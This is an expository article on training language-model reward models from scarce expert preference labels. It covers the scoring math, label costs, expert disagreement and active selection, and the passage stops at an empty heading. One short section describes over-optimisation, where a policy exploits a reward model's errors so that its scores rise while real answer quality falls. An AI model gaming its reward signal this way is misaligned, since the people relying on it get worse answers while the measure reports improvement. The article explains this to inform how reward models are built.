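# Learning reward models for language models from very few expert preference labels

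## What is a reward model, and why are expert labels scarce?

A reward model scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Given a question and two answers, it predicts which answer a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train the language model to give the kind of answers people prefer, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

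RLHF is usually the last of three training stages. First, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers that people have written. After these two stages, the model can still give unhelpful or unsafe answers, and ideal answers are slow and expensive to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write a perfect one. In the third stage, people therefore compare answers instead of writing them.

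Any attentive reader can compare answers to most everyday questions. But only a doctor or a lawyer can reliably judge whether an answer about a drug dose or a filing deadline is right, and their time is expensive. Researchers are therefore interested in training usable reward models from very few expert labels.

### From a doctor's choice to a score

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. Answer A advises against it because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and suggests paracetamol and a call to the clinic. Answer B recommends the usual dose of ibuprofen with food. B sounds sensible and many laypeople would pick it, but a doctor picks A. The question, the two answers and the doctor's mark make one preference pair. The mark records only that the doctor preferred A, with no score or explanation.

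To build a supervised reward model, engineers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small "head" that outputs a single number. They run the question with answer A through the model and get a score r₁, then do the same with answer B and get r₂. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

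P(A preferred to B) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Say the untrained head happens to give A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model puts the chance that the doctor prefers A at 69%. The loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the doctor's actual choice:

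loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the model would have given the doctor's choice a probability of only 31%, for a loss of 1.17. Training adjusts the weights to widen the score gap in favor of the doctor's choice. Each adjustment is scaled by one minus the probability the model gave that choice, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the pairs the model gets wrong change it most. Over many pairs, the scores begin to follow the annotators' choices.

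The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a reward model of this kind can rank two answers without indicating whether the better one is good enough to send to a patient.

The arithmetic also helps explain why having few labels is a problem. Liu and colleagues report that LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta, represents a question and its answer as 4,096 numbers, which the head takes as input. In the simplest design, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers fits the weights. With 4,096 weights and 500 pairs, countless settings of the weights will almost always rank every training pair correctly. These settings will rank some new pairs differently, since one may track dangerous drug combinations while another tracks only the answer's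 length.

### From a score to a better model

The language model that developers want to improve is called the policy. The classic way to train it against a reward model is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes answers to a batch of questions, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO then makes answers that score above this estimate more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

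Left to itself, this procedure will find the reward model's mistakes. If the doctors in a small label set happened to favour cautious answers, the reward model may score caution as such, and the policy may end up sending everyone with a sore knee to the emergency room. Scores rise while real quality falls, which is over-optimisation. The usual brake is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The policy π then maximises

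average reward − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets how much that movement costs. The brake limits the damage from a bad reward model. It can't repair one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer y and multiplies it by e^(r(y)/τ), up to a constant for each question. Turn that equation around (and write β for τ, as is customary) and the reward appears in terms of the policy:

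r(y) = β · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a term that depends only on the question

The last term is intractable, since it involves a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same question, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that preference pairs can train directly:

loss = −log σ( β · log [π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β · log [π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

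At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that the doctor prefers A is 50%. Suppose that after some training the policy gives answer A about 20 times the probability that the reference model gave it (a logarithm of 3) and gives B about 1/150 of the probability that the reference model gave it (a logarithm of −5). With β at 0.1, the gap is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the formula again gives 69%. Small changes to each word's probability can produce factors this large, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. Making each of 200 words 1.5% more likely makes the whole answer about 20 times more likely.

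The quantity β · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] is called the implicit reward. A policy trained with DPO can therefore also serve as a reward model, which prefers whichever of two answers has the higher implicit reward. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026), in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*, trained their medical models with DPO at this same β of 0.1. DPO is simpler to run than PPO, but Liu and colleagues don't think it is the obvious choice when labels are scarce. On their reading of the theory, an explicit reward model can have the advantage when the main concern is getting the most out of each label.

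### Models that write out a judgement

A generative reward model is a language model trained to write out its judgement, often with its reasons before the verdict, instead of giving only a score. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment*, give an example from traditional Chinese medicine. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B on physicians' annotations to rate how well a herbal prescription fits a patient's syndrome. The model also learned to write the kind of rationale a physician would give, including concerns such as toxic combinations and risks in pregnancy.

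An external judge needs no training on the experts' labels, which makes it attractive when labels are scarce. Li and colleagues also used one, giving a larger general-purpose model, Qwen3-32B, the answer to be graded, a reference answer from physicians and scoring instructions written by experts. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) call external judges unreliable and costly, and point out that reward models trained on small datasets often generalise poorly. Their paper, *GEM*, proposes an alternative to both.

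### Entropy and perplexity

Several methods for saving labels rely on measures of how sure a model is. Three of them are easy to confuse.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and token entropy describes how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p · log p

If the model gives 90% to "unsafe" and 10% to "risky", the entropy is 0.33 (with natural logarithms, as throughout). If it gives 25% to each of four words, the entropy is 1.39. Low entropy means the model is confident about what comes next, though it may still be wrong.

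Preference entropy applies the same formula to the two possible outcomes of a comparison. In the warfarin example, the reward model gave A a 69% chance of being preferred and B 31%, for an entropy of 0.62, close to the maximum of 0.69 at 50–50. At 95% to 5%, it would be 0.20. Preference entropy can be high even when token entropy is low at every step, because the policy may fluently write two answers that the reward model scores equally.

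Perplexity is computed on an existing text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in that text. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues use perplexity to measure how likely their medical models are to produce a known correct answer. Token entropy can be computed without a known answer because it depends only on the model's own probabilities.

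### What an expert label costs

The price of expert judgement is fairly easy to see because firms that recruit professionals to train and grade AI models advertise their rates. Mercor's *Medical Expert*, a listing from about 2025 by one of the largest such firms, offered US doctors $130 to $150 an hour, plus a bonus of $30 an hour for top performers. Lawyers can get more. LinkedIn's *Legal AI Trainer, $150-$200/hour* (2026) offered senior attorneys the rate in its title, and OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026) offered $140 to $400. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, also gives $400 for a civil rights attorney, compared with $170 for a physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer.

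The $400 is the maximum for one specialism, and typical pay is much lower. DataAnnotation, another recruiter, starts lawyers at $50 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job boards, compared platforms' median advertised rates in the four weeks to 4 December 2026. For medical and nursing work, the medians ranged from $37 to $180 an hour, and for law from $20 to $141. These figures mix countries and levels of seniority. Fortune (2026) reported from Mercor's website that the company's average across all fields was $86 an hour in January 2026. Mercor has since put it above $95.

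Writing an expert answer is slow. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering research-level questions for OpenAI's use, at about two hours a question, or $200 an answer. Comparing two finished answers is faster, but annotators may still have to check a guideline or a precedent before they can choose. If each comparison takes ten minutes and experts earn $150 an hour, one label costs $25 and 30,000 labels cost $750,000. Having three experts label every pair, so that one person's mistake or quirk doesn't decide the result, raises the total to $2.25 million.

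The largest AI companies can pay that. Fortune puts Mercor's payments to experts at about $2 million a day, and Gold, in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, quotes an analyst's estimate of at least $17 billion for the whole industry. A hospital, a law firm or a university group can't afford such prices, so cost makes expert labels scarce mostly for them.

Money doesn't remove the other obstacles, one of which is specialisation. Mercor's listing required a medical degree and two years of clinical practice in the US, and OpenTrain AI's required an active licence to practise law. DataAnnotation divides its legal work into constitutional, commercial and criminal law, among other areas. A thousand labels spread evenly over five specialties leave only two hundred for each, and a reward model may learn little about oncology from a paediatrician's choices.

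Privacy also limits expert labeling. The most realistic questions come from patient records, which a hospital can't simply send to annotators over the internet. Li and colleagues had to remove names and other identifying details from their cases and get a hospital ethics committee's approval. External judges raise the same concern when they run on another company's computers, since every question has to be sent there for grading. Li and colleagues ran their judge on their own server.

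### GPT-4's labels and fifteen physicians' labels

Most teams have used a strong language model instead of experts to label preferences. The best-known medical example is UltraMedical-Preference, a set of about 103,000 samples ranked by GPT-4. In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) collected answers to each question from eight models and had GPT-4 score them. They labeled the top answer "chosen" and a random one of the others "rejected". The whole project, including synthesizing new questions and writing answers, cost roughly $20,000, mostly in GPT-4 fees. At $25 a label, the same money would have paid for about 800 comparisons by doctors.

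However, the labels are GPT-4's opinions, and some features of the design bias them further towards GPT-4. One of the eight models was a version of GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues knew that GPT-4 may favour its own answers, so they used a newer GPT-4 as the judge, which seems a weak remedy. When several answers tied for first place, they chose GPT-4's.

Three experts with at least three years of research experience in biomedicine checked 1,000 pairs set aside for testing, using academic search engines to look things up. They kept the 777 pairs on which at least two of them agreed. The experts' preference differed from GPT-4's in 163 of those, about one in five. If the test pairs are like the rest, about 20,000 of the 103,000 labels would differ from an expert's. The labels may still be worth their price, but a model trained on them mainly learns GPT-4's preferences. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues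 used the dataset as the medical part of the preference data for their own models.

Li and colleagues instead recruited 15 early-career physicians of traditional Chinese medicine to annotate 12,982 cases from Xiyuan Hospital in Beijing. The physicians came from the same five departments as the records. Each case had six candidate prescriptions, and the annotators identified the cause of the illness, then the functions of each prescription, then whether it fitted the patient's syndrome. The 10,000 cases used for training involved some 60,000 prescriptions, an average of 4,000 per physician. Even at five minutes per prescription, that would take each physician more than 300 hours. The physicians were taking part in a research project of the China Academy of Chinese Medical Sciences, which probably explains how the project could get so much of their time.

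The resulting reward model correctly classified 98.5% of 2,982 held-out cases as a match or a mismatch between prescription and syndrome. Its accuracy was 100% in internal medicine, surgery and paediatrics, which suggests that many of the mismatched prescriptions were easy to spot. Judging whether a prescription fits a syndrome is also easier than choosing between two prescriptions that a competent physician might write, and preference pairs often require that harder choice. Experts checked the model's written analyses of 50 prescriptions and found 90% correct.

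### How few is "few"?

Researchers use the term "few-shot" for very different amounts of data. The older sense is putting a few worked examples into a model's prompt without changing its weights. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues use it that way when they add three "few-shot examples" to the instructions for a model that generates training data. Zhao and colleagues use it for a training set of 3,000 preference pairs, which is small compared with the 30,000 to 100,000 or more that ordinary pipelines use. Two "few-shot" results may therefore not be comparable.

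Work on scarce expert labels uses label counts in roughly two ranges, both well below the usual one. The costs here assume the same $25 per label.

| Number of labels | What they are for | Cost if experts supply them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 130 | Examples in a prompt, or steering a model that can already judge | $125 to $3,250 |
| 500 to 3,000 | Training a model's weights | $12,500 to $75,000 |
| 30,000 and upwards | Ordinary RLHF pipelines | $750,000 and upwards |

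A single clinic could collect the labels in the first row in a few afternoons, but the second row takes a grant or a committed department. The Chinese medicine project has 10,000 training cases, which is more than either of these rows but well short of the third.

Not all of these labels can be used for training, because the same experts also have to supply the test labels. Suppose a team with 500 labels holds back 100 for testing, and its reward model agrees with the doctors on 75 of them. The true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 66% to 84%, which is wide enough to hide most differences between methods.

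## How many labels does an ordinary reward model need, and what does expert disagreement cost?

With few labels, a reward model can fit every training pair by scoring answers on length instead of accuracy. Only pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate can distinguish the two. Each additional feature creates more possible confusions of this kind, so the model needs more pairs.

### An error bound for the simplest reward model

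Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give this a precise form. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_Σ ≤ C · √[(d + log(1/δ)) / n]

θ\* is the vector of true weights, which generate the experts' choices, and θ̂ is the vector of learned weights. The number of features is d, and the number of comparisons is n. The bound fails with probability at most δ. Lowering δ loosens the bound only slightly, since the logarithm is about 3 at δ = 0.05, which is small compared with the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the number of labels.

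The subscript Σ means that errors count only in directions where the compared answers differed. If no pair in the dataset compares a safe dose with a dangerous one, the bound does not limit the model's error in scoring doses.

Since C is unknown, we can only calculate ratios between errors. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and going from 500 to 30,000 comparisons cuts it to about an eighth. Zhu and colleagues note that no estimator can improve on this rate in general.

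The bound is only a guide for a fine-tuned language model, because engineers usually train all the weights, not just those of the last layer. If d counted all 7 billion weights, the formula would rule out learning anything from 3,000 pairs, which is plainly wrong. The 4,096 figure may also be too pessimistic, because features of real questions and answers tend to vary together. If cardiologists' preferences depended on only 50 independent directions, a model might learn much about them from 500 pairs. But it's hard to know that number of directions in advance.

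*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a result that learning from a finite sample depends on how lopsided the preferences are and how well the comparisons connect the answers, as well as on the number of comparisons. If no comparisons link two groups of answers, either directly or through other answers, only shared features can determine the groups' relative scores.

A small error in the weights doesn't guarantee good answers. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which always choosing the top-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons one collects. An answer that rarely appears in the data can get the highest score by luck, and a policy that picks the top-scoring answer will then choose it. To prevent this, they use pessimism, which lowers the scores of answers that the data barely cover.

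### Learning curves from 2022 and 2026

In the best-known experiment on data size, OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators, whose labels were too expensive, with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its labels to train other reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference.

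At $25 a label, 2,000 comparisons cost $50,000, so if that number were a fixed threshold, many of the datasets a hospital or law firm could afford would be too small. But Gao and colleagues warned that one of their findings, that larger models didn't cross the threshold much earlier than small ones, might be an artefact of their setup. It surprised them, and other experiments inside OpenAI contradicted it. Their models also belonged to the GPT-3 generation of 2020.

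Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with much newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and they trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each trained model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each test question, and the large model scored the picks. The peak gain closely followed

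gain = a + b · √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons. The logarithm comes from thinking of the task as picking the best from a pool. The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9. More comparisons let the model pick reliably from a larger pool, but each enlargement brings less.

This curve is steepest at the start. By the formula, 29% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by 3,000, another 37% comes between 3,000 and 30,000, and the remaining third comes after that. There is no sign of a flat stretch up to 2,000 comparisons. Model size can't explain the difference from the 2022 results, since the smallest Qwen3 model has a fifth as many parameters as the largest model Gao and colleagues trained. Better pretraining is the likelier reason, though the two experiments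 differ in other ways too.

This curve is not a reliable guide to how many expert labels a team needs. Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons for every question, so their 600 comparisons cover two questions and 3,000 cover ten. A team with 3,000 expert labels would normally spread them over far more questions and might learn more from them. On the other hand, the labels in the study came from a single model and were perfectly consistent. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the curve kept its shape but fitted the results less closely. They suspect that noisy labels need larger samples before the pattern is clear.

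Researchers already rely on very small sets of expert labels. For *MedGUIDE* (2025), a test of clinical decision-making, six experts scored 500 multiple-choice questions on five criteria, and a reward model trained on those scores rated the other 15,500. Any inconsistency in the experts' scores could affect the ratings of 31 times as many questions.

### How often experts agree

Clinicians often disagree when they compare model answers. In the evaluation of *MedSonor* (2026), a medical language model that takes clinical audio as input, six physicians judged the same 18 comparisons and could choose a tie. Two physicians made the same choice 59.6% of the time, though with so few comparisons the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. All six agreed on only four comparisons. The two senior physicians agreed with each other no more often than the junior ones did.

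How often experts agree depends heavily on the question. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared a model trained for therapy with its base model. Excluding ties, each clinician matched the majority of the others on 80.0% of questions about safety but only 65.5% of those about overall preference. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), physicians checked single steps of medical reasoning for errors and agreed on 84.7%. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, two experts agreed well on whether an answer soothed the user but much less on whether it endorsed the user's view.

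Raw percentages can flatter. If two experts each favour the same model 90% of the time for unrelated reasons, they'll agree on 82% of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The physicians who checked reasoning steps reached 0.69. In the therapy study, Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, was 0.18 for safety and 0.05 for overall preference, with ties included. Kappa drops when nearly all the labels are the same, so raw agreement is worth reporting alongside it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), for example, physicians judged most answers from two weak models incorrect, and their raw agreement was high while the chance-corrected figure was lower.

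### Slips, missing context and professional judgement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, such as misreading a dose or clicking the wrong button. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how much, because its clinicians both chose between two answers and rated each one. In about 5,200 votes with complete data, clinicians picked the answer they had rated less safe 4.0% of the time, and the one they had rated less accurate 2.1% of the time. Some of these choices were probably deliberate, since an answer can be slightly less safe and much more useful. A slip that affected both the rating and the choice would not show up. Even so, rates this low make it unlikely that carelessness explains most of the disagreement.

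Other disagreements arise because experts fill in missing context differently. A paediatrician and a geriatrician may picture different patients, and experts from different countries may assume different filing deadlines. Stating the patient's age or the jurisdiction in the question removes much of this disagreement.

Specialist knowledge also matters for the labels, as Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) found in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* when they looked at datasets of rulings by the European Court of Human Rights. One dataset had 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation", but the Court had found no violation in only 652 of them. The Court had declared most of the others inadmissible and never decided them on the merits. Their own study concerned the passages that support a ruling, not model answers, and its four legal experts went through twelve pilot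 decisions in four rounds before settling their guidelines.

Genuine differences in professional judgement are harder to remove. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians chose what to do in 50 cases where the choice depended on values. Some pairs agreed on 82% of the cases and others on only 38%.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined why experts disagree. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, three psychiatrists rated 360 answers to mental health questions on eight scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects the answers rather than the raters, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for stating the limits of AI, because the answers didn't remind users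 that they were talking to an AI. Another thought an answer only had to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy.

Pairwise comparison would remove the part of this disagreement that comes from some raters being stricter than others. A rater who gives nearly everything a 2 can still pick the better of two answers. But the psychiatrists also had different priorities, which can change which answer they prefer. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, another whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third whether it suited the person's culture. Disagreement was highest on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and lowest on ADHD, so the labels were least consistent on some of the most dangerous topics.

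### 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times?

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each expert finds it with probability q, and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80

This gives q = 0.887, so two experts who agree 80% of the time are each right about 89% of the time. (The equation also has the solution q = 0.113, in which both are usually wrong, and the agreement rate alone can't rule this out.) A majority vote of three such experts is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or about 96%.

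At $25 a label, a team with $75,000 can buy one label for each of 3,000 pairs or three labels for each of 1,000. The first set is probably better for training, even though it will contain about 340 wrong labels and the second about 35.

A wrong label roughly cancels a right one, so the net signal in each label is 2q − 1. The random scatter stays about the same, so a label's value for estimation is roughly proportional to (2q − 1)². This factor is 0.60 for a single expert, which makes 3,000 single labels worth about 1,800 perfect ones. It is 0.86 for a majority of three, which makes 1,000 triple-labelled pairs worth about 860. If error falls with the square root of the number of labels, as in the bound above, the 3,000 single labels give an error about 30% lower than the 1,000 triple-labelled pairs.

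The result holds for any level of expert accuracy, not just 80%. A majority vote of three experts makes a label at most 2.25 times as valuable, but costs three times as much. The exception is when pairs are scarce, for instance because the questions come from patient records that someone has to anonymise first.

Repeated labels hold more information than a majority vote uses, since a 3–0 result suggests a clearer preference than 2–1. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to give larger score gaps to pairs on which annotators agreed more. On a dataset with four annotations per pair, this method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's score on an outside benchmark while using about 30% fewer pairs. Buying four labels per pair to save 30% of the pairs looks like a poor use of money, but a team that already has the labels should use them.

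### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Labeling each pair several times is much more useful for test data. Under the same assumptions, a perfect reward model would agree with a single expert's labels only 89% of the time, because 11% of those labels are wrong. It would agree with the majority label of three experts 96% of the time. If a reward model agrees with single labels on 75% of test pairs, and its errors are independent of the expert's, it is correct on about 82% and would score 80% against majority labels. The score rises by five points without any change to the model, so accuracies from studies with different numbers of annotators per pair aren't directly comparable.

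This also affects claims that a model agrees with experts more than they agree with each other. *What Users Cannot See* points out that averaging or voting removes individual quirks from the reference labels, so agreement with the group can exceed agreement between two members. In the therapy study by Beikzadeh and colleagues, a language model judge matched the clinicians' majority on overall preference 70.3% of the time, compared with 65.5% for individual clinicians, even though the judge picked the same model as the winner on every one of those questions.

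### When experts are wrong together

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which there is good reason to doubt. Elhassan and colleagues found that the answers clinicians preferred were systematically longer. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. Clarity and completeness are virtues, but a polished, wrong answer that misleads one doctor will probably mislead the next. Their agreement then counts as evidence of accuracy even though it partly reflects a shared weakness.

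The table shows three situations in which two experts agree on exactly 80% of pairs.

| Why the experts agree on 80% | One expert is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors at the same rate on all pairs | 89% | 96% |
| All are wrong together on 10% of pairs, with independent errors on the rest | 79% | 86% |
| All are right on 60% of pairs and guess on the rest | 80% | 80% |

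In the second row, adding experts cannot raise the figure above 90%. In the third, extra votes don't help, because a majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess. Real label sets probably mix all three cases, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine the mixture.

Larger panels make labels more repeatable. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports ratings of counselling transcripts by 8 to 10 experts. On four of the five measures, reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert and roughly 0.79 to 0.84 for the panel average. But high reliability means only that a similar panel would give similar averages, even if its members share a bias. Where experts belong to different schools of thought, the majority view depends on who is on the panel. Two psychiatrists who put safety first will outvote one who cares most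 about whether the patient seeks help, and a reward model trained on their votes will learn the majority's view as if it were the profession's.

A team can find out which situation it is in with few extra labels by having all its experts judge some of the same comparisons. In the *MedSonor* evaluation, six physicians each judged 18 shared comparisons and 102 of their own, so their 720 judgements covered 630 different comparisons and still gave an estimate of agreement. If the experts also discuss the shared comparisons they disagree on, they can correct slips and add missing context to the questions. Where they still disagree, someone has to decide whose judgement the reward model should follow.

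## Which cases should the experts be asked to label?

Unlabelled pairs cost almost nothing. A hospital that can pay for 500 labels can have a language model write answers to 20,000 questions overnight, but it must then choose which 500 pairs its doctors will label. The simplest method is to draw them at random. Active selection instead means choosing the pairs whose labels should improve the reward model most.

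### The selection loop

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts. In each round, they drew 2,048 fresh posts at random and had the model write two summaries of each. They scored every pair with a selection rule and sent the 128 highest-scoring pairs to the labeller, so four rounds used 512 labels. After each round of labelling, they added the new labels to those from earlier rounds and retrained the model with DPO from its original weights.

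The loop takes more computing time than random choice, and the experts have to work in rounds because the second batch depends on their labels for the first. Retraining after every label would be ideal in theory, but it is impractical because the experts would have to wait each time. Batches of 50 to a few hundred are a common compromise.

### Three meanings of "uncertain"

Most selection rules look for cases about which the model is uncertain, but researchers use that word for at least three different quantities.

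One is the entropy of the generated text. Muldrew and colleagues estimated it by having the model write eight answers to the same prompt and averaging the negative logarithms of their probabilities. A high value means that the model could have answered in many ways. That may be because it doesn't know the right dose, or only because there are many ways to phrase the same advice. (GEM applies entropy to a model's own reasoning in order to score it, which is a different use.)

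Another measure is preference entropy. In bits (natural-logarithm values divided by 0.69), it is 1 when the reward model gives answer A a 50% chance of being preferred, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. A rule that maximises entropy will therefore pick the 50% pair from these three.

However, a prediction of 50% can have two different causes. Suppose cardiologists are evenly split between two answers to a healthy 78-year-old who asks about starting a statin. The reward model's 50% is then correct. Another pair of answers concerns a rare drug interaction that never came up in training. Every cardiologist would choose the same answer, but the model predicts 50% because it hasn't learned which answer is better. A hundred labels on the statin pair would cost $2,500 and confirm that cardiologists are split, while one or two labels on the drug interaction pair could also improve the model's predictions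 on other pairs.

The third quantity separates these cases. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, trained several small reward models on the same labels and compared their predictions:

removable uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If all the models predict 50%, the difference between the two terms is zero. If half predict A with near certainty and the other half predict B with near certainty, the average is still 50%, but their predictions conflict, and more labels could show which models are right.

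| What the models predict for A | Average | Preference entropy (bits) | Removable uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Half say 99%, half say 1% | 50% | 1 | 0.92 |
| All say 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
| All say 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0 |

Preference entropy ranks the first two rows equally, and only removable uncertainty ranks the second higher. Neither measure would select the pair in the last row. Text entropy can't be calculated from the table because it depends on how the answers were generated, not on which one is better. Removable uncertainty is also only an estimate. Reward models built on the same language model may all make the same wrong prediction, in which case the formula gives zero removable uncertainty.

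### Large gaps or near-ties?

Muldrew and colleagues' main rule selects pairs like the one in the last row. It chooses those with the largest gap between the two implicit rewards, where the model is most confident about which answer the labeller will prefer. The combined version first uses text entropy to narrow down the prompts, then uses the reward gap to select pairs.

Selecting the pairs the model is most confident about can be useful because confident mistakes change the model most. When the model is 99% sure, training scales the adjustment by 0.01 if the prediction is right, so the label changes almost nothing, and by 0.99 if it is wrong. The rule therefore relies on many confident predictions being wrong early in training, and Muldrew and colleagues found many such mistakes among the pairs it selected.

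Tests of the reward-gap rule used two models of about 800 million parameters, with GPT-4 as the labeller and nine runs for each setting. One model continued movie reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarised Reddit posts. The rule raised the win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points on average. With 256 labels on movie reviews, the trained model beat its starting version 82% of the time, compared with 76% for random choice. The difference fell to two points by 768 labels. On summaries, 384 selected labels gave a win rate of 58% against human-written summaries, compared with 56% from 512 random labels.

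Choosing cases by text entropy alone did about as well as choosing at random. Combining it with the reward gap helped slightly on movie reviews but not consistently on summaries. None of the rules showed a real difference from the others after the first 128 labels. Before any training, every implicit reward is zero, so the reward gap can't be used to rank cases.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite. They want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, so they spend labels where the ranking is still in doubt. For each pair, they estimate the reward gap and a margin of error, and select the pair with the highest value of

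margin of error − |estimated gap|

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 with a margin of error of 2. The true gap is probably between 1 and 5, so A is probably better, and the score is −1. Another pair has an estimated gap of 0.2 with a margin of 1. Its true gap could be positive or negative, and the score is 0.8. A rule based only on the margin of error would choose the first pair for labeling, although its ranking is already clear.

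In theory, the reduction in labels can be large. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d unrelated kinds of comparison, where one true gap is a small ε and the rest are 1. Spreading labels evenly requires a number proportional to d/ε², while their rule requires a number proportional to d + 1/ε² (ignoring logarithms). With 50 kinds and a small gap of 0.1, these expressions equal 5,000 and 150.

They tested the rule on existing human labels from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, training only a scoring head on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. Reward models trained on the cases it selected predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained on cases selected at random or by four other rules. They also tended to pick better answers from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, though some of those differences were within the margin of error.

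Looking for near-ties without considering the margin of error can go badly wrong. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun, 40 of 100 pairs were close and all tested the same feature. A rule that always took the smallest estimated gap spent its labels on them and learned little about the rest. Liu and colleagues give a formula that shows another danger. In a simple reward model, the information from one label is proportional to

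p(1 − p) × (difference in features)²

where p is the predicted chance that A wins. The first factor is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, which favours near-ties. But two answers that are almost word for word the same also get a prediction of 50%, and since their features barely differ, a label on them is worth almost nothing.

Zhao and Jun's theory also assumes that no pair is exactly tied. On the statin question, the true gap is zero, so no number of labels would determine its sign, and the score would stay positive. A team using this rule should cap the number of labels for each question.

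### Why the two rules can both work

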